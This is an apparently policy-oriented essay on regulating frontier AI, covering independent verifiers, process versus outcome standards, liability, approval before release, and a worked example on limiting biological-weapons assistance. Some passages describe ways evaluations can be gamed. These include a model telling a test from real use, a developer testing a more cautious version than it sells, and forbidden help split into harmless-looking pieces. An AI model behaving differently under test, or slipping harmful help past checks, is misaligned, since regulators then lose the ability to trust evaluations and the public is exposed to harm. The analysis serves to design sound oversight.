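Officials would get independent evidence by repeating some examinations. If a verifier completes ten a year and wrongly passes three, and officials repeat two chosen at random, they have a 53 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. Over two years the chance is 78 per cent. The officials would also need enough skill to see the error when they repeat the work. Repeating two examinations in ten is practical only because there would be few verifiers. ARI includes a version of this check, in which the government keeps a share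 of the examinations.

Liability is less effective than its supporters hope when a verifier is small. A firm with $5 million in yearly fees could not pay for $1 billion of damage, just as New Zealand's small builders could not pay for their leaky houses. ARI would give verifiers some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same developers, and reduce that protection once the public depended on the verifiers' work.

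### Paying and assigning verifiers

ARI would send developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, so that a developer could not delay or cut a payment after a bad report. The blueprint also limits the share of income a verifier may get from any one developer and requires verifiers to rotate.

Paying verifiers through a fund would not be enough to make them independent of developers. VET FEE-HELP colleges competed for students even though the government paid them, because the fee followed the student's choice. A verifier that a developer has chosen knows that the developer can choose someone else next time, whoever pays. Assigning verifiers removes that pressure, so the assigned second verifier in ARI's plan is probably a stronger safeguard than the fund. ARI also wants a review whenever two examinations of the same developer differ markedly. But if both examinations used the same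 tests, they could agree and both be wrong. An assigned verifier may also be tempted to please the regulator instead of the developer.

Ball wants many verifiers, because competition allows experiments and keeps rules from growing steadily more complicated. With so few developers, the number of verifiers would matter a lot. If five developers each needed two examinations in each of ARI's five risk areas, there would be 50 examinations in a round. Ten verifiers would do five each, and some might get most of their income from one developer. Three verifiers would do about 17 each and could spread them over all five developers, but removing one would cut capacity by a third. A number in between, with limits on each verifier's income from any one client, looks safer, although nobody has tested this in AI.

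Agencies would also need to share information, which Australia's education department was slow to do with ASQA. Reports of AI incidents already go to separate offices in California and Europe, and New York will add another. A body that licenses verifiers should receive these reports automatically, since an incident at a certified company is one of the few outside signs that its verifier missed something. The law would have to protect trade secrets, but agencies should not have to negotiate their own information-sharing agreements after a problem arises.

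Finally, a regulator must be able to act while a company appeals, which Australia's education department mostly could not do. ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

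Lawmakers could apply the same approach to verifiers by letting the regulator suspend one immediately and examine its clients itself during the appeal. The regulator would then need enough staff to take over the work. If the suspended firm were one of three and each of its 17 examinations cost $500,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $8.5 million, most of what the US centre now receives in a year.

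## Process and outcome standards for frontier AI

Lawmakers have to decide what inspectors should check, whoever employs them. Current laws mostly require AI developers to write and follow their own safety plans, and none limits the harm a model may do. Coglianese and Lazer sorted rules into process standards, management-based rules and outcome standards, and worked out when a government should choose each one.

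### Two questions for choosing a rule

Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can usually find out how to prevent harm more cheaply than the government can. But if prevention would cost the firm money, it has little reason to look for a way to do it or to share what it finds. The government therefore needs a rule that it can afford to enforce and that makes firms use what they know.

The choice of standard depends on whether the government can cheaply measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, and on whether the firms work in similar ways and use technology that changes little over the years.

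| | Firms alike, with stable methods | Firms differ, or methods change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Harm cheap to measure | Outcome or process standard | Outcome standard |
| Harm costly to measure | Process standard | Management-based rule |

Carbon dioxide belongs in the top row, because a regulator can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns. Chemical accidents belong at the bottom right because they are rare, no simple test shows how safely a plant handles its chemicals, and the American workplace rules on them cover more than 25,000 very different sites.

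Frontier AI developers copy one another's methods and are fairly alike at any one time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) counts only five to ten of them in the United States. But their methods change quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and nearly all its rivals soon adopted the approach. Developers had been expected to spend about 99 per cent of a model's training computation on the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers thought the later stages took 10 to 20 per cent. A process standard written in early 2024 for the first stage alone would have missed much of what made the next models better.

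The uses differ even more than the methods. A restaurant might use a general-purpose model to take orders, then let it answer questions about allergens, where a mistake could kill someone. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives this example and concludes that management-based rules are arguably the only kind suited to such models.

That conclusion is too broad if it covers every risk from these models, because a regulator can ask the two questions about each part of a problem separately. American meat plants must write their own plans for controlling hazards, but the government also sets limits on the *Salmonella* and *E. coli* in samples of their meat. AI regulators could combine process and outcome rules in a similar way if some harms are easier to measure than others.

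### Harms that people can count

An outcome standard can work for AI harms that are frequent and visible, such as dangerous medical advice or a bad reply to someone who mentions suicide. Suppose a regulator allows a harmful reply in at most 1 per cent of conversations about suicide. It draws 10,000 such conversations at random, with names removed, and finds a harmful reply in 60. The rate is 0.6 per cent, give or take 0.15 percentage points, so the developer passes.

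The regulator would count bad replies, which is easier than counting the people they hurt. To know how many deaths a model caused, it would need to know how many would have happened anyway. The same difficulty arose in measuring the effect of American job training. Counting victims would also miss frequent but hidden harms, because a person who loses money to a fraudulent email may never learn that AI wrote it.

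An outcome standard can also use test results from before release, because someone can run the tests and count the failures. But the results are only a proxy for harm, and a firm may learn to score well without reducing the real danger. Tests for dangerous abilities have a further weakness, because a developer whose model must not have an ability benefits from a low score, unlike a student sitting an exam. Getting a model's best performance takes skill and time. The developer's own staff usually know best how to do it but have little reason to try their hardest, while outsiders who do try may not know how.

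A regulator cannot enforce an outcome standard for rare catastrophes by counting them, because the first one it counted might be the disaster the standard is meant to prevent. It could instead run trials in which a catastrophic failure would be detected without causing harm, but it would need a very large number of them.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent standard rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

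(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand trials without a failure support the claim that a model's failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in all if the model fails once.

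A developer also needs a model much safer than the limit to be confident of passing. A model that fails once in ten million trials has a tenth of the failure rate the rule allows, but it would still have about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

Computers could run three million short trials, and another model could grade most of them. Making the trials resemble real use is harder. The calculation applies only to the kind of request that the tester samples, and people who want to do harm do not send typical requests. They try one wording after another until something works, then share it. A tester would learn little about how the model responds to them from three million ordinary questions. The result also does not carry over if the model can tell a test from real use, or if the developer changes the model afterwards.

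Even a true failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day at that rate. That might be tolerable if the failures were rude answers, but not if they were working instructions for a weapon.

Developers' safety records could not replace the trials, just as they could not distinguish a careful verifier from a lax one. To support a claim that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent, a regulator would need 300 years of operation without a catastrophe, or 60 from each of five developers. By then the models would have changed too much for the early years to count as evidence.

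Outcome standards can still apply to events that come before a catastrophe, such as attacks that get past a model's safeguards in an exercise. The limits on *Salmonella* work this way, since inspectors count bacteria on meat rather than deaths. But scientists know how *Salmonella* makes people ill, while nobody has comparable evidence on how many successful attacks in an exercise correspond to one real disaster, so a limit on such attacks would rest partly on judgement.

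### Starting with principles

Lawmakers who cannot yet write a precise rule can set a general principle instead. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, with rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Rules are clearer and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but someone has to judge how they apply in each case.

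They applied this comparison to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023. They thought most requirements should stay fairly general for now, because experts still disagreed about questions such as which dangerous abilities need which safeguards. Reporting was an exception, since governments already know roughly what information they want. They recommended starting with principles, watching developers closely, and adding specific rules as good practice becomes clear. A developer might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

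The proposal depends on regulators finding it easier to judge a developer's methods than to prescribe them. This is plausible, because an expert can often spot a hole in an argument without being able to write a better one. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, which may make it hard for them to judge methods too. American meat inspectors worked in every plant and could see whether staff followed the plan, but most could not judge whether the plan itself was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

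A regulator would have far fewer AI developers to review than training providers, but the developers' plans would probably be harder to judge. A legislature could also pass the principles but never fund the experts, which would leave developers to decide for themselves what risk was acceptable. Schuett and colleagues treat building up the regulator as urgent, so a government that adopts only the principles has not adopted their proposal.

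Whether general rules should come before specific ones is also open to dispute. They note that American nuclear regulation began with specific rules, which regulators later loosened with more general ones. They would favour more specific rules from the start if good safety measures already existed and people outside the companies could improve on them. Lawmakers who think this is already true of one risk, such as the theft of models, could write specific rules for it without waiting for the other risks.

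### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is the purest outcome standard, because a firm may work however it likes but must pay for the harm it causes. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American tort law, which lets injured people sue, already applies to AI developers. If a user asks a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, the victims could argue that its developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they could win even if the developer had been careful, but courts rarely extend it to new activities.

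Lawsuits have some advantages over a regulator. Nobody has to predict the harm, and a company will find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so a developer that meets only the legal minimum can still lose.

Liability deters the largest harms least, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would gain if the developer spent up to that much each year to remove the risk. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million a year, and fear of lawsuits would justify only a twentieth of the spending.

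Victims must also show which model caused the harm, and a final judgment can take years or decades. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should supplement regulation and cannot replace it, although they think it could fill part of the gap until regulation arrives. Like an outcome standard, liability suits harms that people can see and count and that a company can afford to pay for.

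### Approval before release

A regulator that must approve each model can act before anyone is hurt, and its power does not depend on the developer's wealth. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing whose results determine whether a firm may take its next step, such as selling the product. Because the regulator can refuse approval, it can also set the terms of the tests. Firms then test more than they would by choice, since the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do.

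The decision can only be as good as the tests. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they have well-established ways to estimate its frequency. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the 3/*n* calculation suggests a rate of at most about 1 in 1,000. Rarer effects may appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug, and the regulator can then withdraw it. Withdrawal would be much less useful against an AI catastrophe, which might be over before anyone could withdraw the model.

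An AI regulator would therefore often have to decide on inconclusive evidence. If it refused every model it could not show to be safe, it might approve almost nothing. If it approved every model that passed the available tests, the public might take its approval as proof of safety, much as Australian students trusted a college's registration. Advocates of approval can fairly reply that without it the developer makes the same decision on the same evidence, and has more to gain than a regulator from releasing the model. The law would still have to set a limit on how much doubt the regulator may accept. Without that limit, a licensing system could be very strict or very lax, depending on who ran it.

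### Plans that exist only on paper

Regulators usually use management-based rules where nobody can measure the harm, and many people fear that AI developers will satisfy such rules with paperwork. Evidence from food safety gives this fear some support. American officials inspected fish processors about once a year, and on about half the visits the production line they had chosen to inspect was not running, so they could only read the records. Three years after the rules began, most of the processors' plans still did not comply. In 2000 and 2001, officials reviewed 47 meat plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of them, the hazard analysis was incomplete.

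Coglianese and Lazer use an example to show why a firm might avoid looking for hazards. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to save $1 million. It is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that it will reveal a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing. The average value falls to:

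0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm is better off not looking for hazards, even if looking is free. An AI developer is in a similar position if a thorough test could delay a profitable release. The regulator therefore has to make firms search for hazards as well as fix the ones they find, and be able to tell a serious search from a token one.

Yet the food rules seem to have done some good. After they began, *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. The fall cannot be credited to the plans alone, because the same reform introduced government limits on *Salmonella*, and the figures do not account for other causes. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum 2025) cites better evidence from studies of laws that require firms to make plans, which found less toxic air pollution and fewer illnesses from juice. It recommends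 the same approach for AI, but warns that firms may "go through the motions" unless regulators or other outsiders audit them.

Nobody can check or enforce a direct limit on catastrophes. For those risks, a plan that outsiders test is probably better than a limit on results, even though people who distrust plans often prefer such limits.

### One limit on dangerous biology, written three ways

A government that wanted to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons could write a rule in any of these hypothetical forms.

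| Kind of rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Process standard | Remove every document on an official list from the training data, and run an approved filter on all requests |
| Management-based rule | Work out how the model could help someone make a biological weapon, set a limit, test the model and act if it exceeds the limit |
| Outcome standard | Release only models that give government testers forbidden help in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts |

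A developer could follow the process standard exactly and still release a dangerous model. The developer could delete the listed papers but keep translations and summaries of them, or the model could work out the same facts from ordinary textbooks. Coglianese and Crum describe a similar problem, in which a model that never sees a person's race can still discriminate by using zip codes. The developer could also set the filter to block only requests that name a listed germ, or leave it off the version it sells to other companies.

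To catch this, an inspector would have to search the training data directly, because the developer's list of deletions would not show what remained. The inspector would also need the filter's settings and logs for every product. Even then, the inspector would know only that the developer had taken the required steps, and someone would still have to test what the model could do.

The easiest way to game the management-based rule is to write a narrow list of dangers. The developer might test whether its model can explain how to grow a germ, but not whether it can tell a beginner why an experiment failed. Coglianese and Lazer expected food companies to leave out hazards that were expensive to fix and that inspectors were unlikely to find. The developer could also choose a generous limit or cut its testing short, as it can under California's law.

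An inspector who read only the finished plan would probably miss all of this. A biologist could write a separate list of dangers before reading the developer's, then ask about each difference. Earlier drafts might show whether someone removed a danger from the list, and interviews might explain why. The inspector would also need engineers who could repeat the tests with more time and better tools. Most regulators don't yet have such staff, and hiring them would cost more than reading plans.

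By the 3/*n* calculation, the outcome standard would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A developer could pass by training its model to refuse anything that resembles the test, or nearly all biology questions, including those from people developing vaccines. It could also submit a more cautious version for testing than the one it sells. And if the rule judges each answer separately, the model could pass while giving a patient user the forbidden help in 20 harmless-looking pieces.

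The inspector would therefore need to test the version that customers use, with new, secret questions from people trying hard to get around the safeguards. Some of the tests should be long conversations, with an expert judging the answers as a whole. The inspector should also ask ordinary biology questions and count the refusals, so that a developer cannot pass by making the model useless.

Counting forbidden answers does not show whether the model makes an attack more likely, because a person might find the same help elsewhere. A more direct test would give beginners a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty and let half of them, chosen at random, use the model. If 10 per cent of those without it succeeded, the government would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 15 per cent. Such a trial could take months, and the developer might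 replace the model before it ended.

The government could combine the management-based rule with a smaller version of the government test, so that the developer has to look for dangers nobody has listed and outsiders check some of its answers. A simple process standard requiring developers to keep the logs of their tests and filters for two years would help with both. An inspector could check compliance with a yes or no, and could examine the logs when a developer's account of its own testing seemed doubtful.
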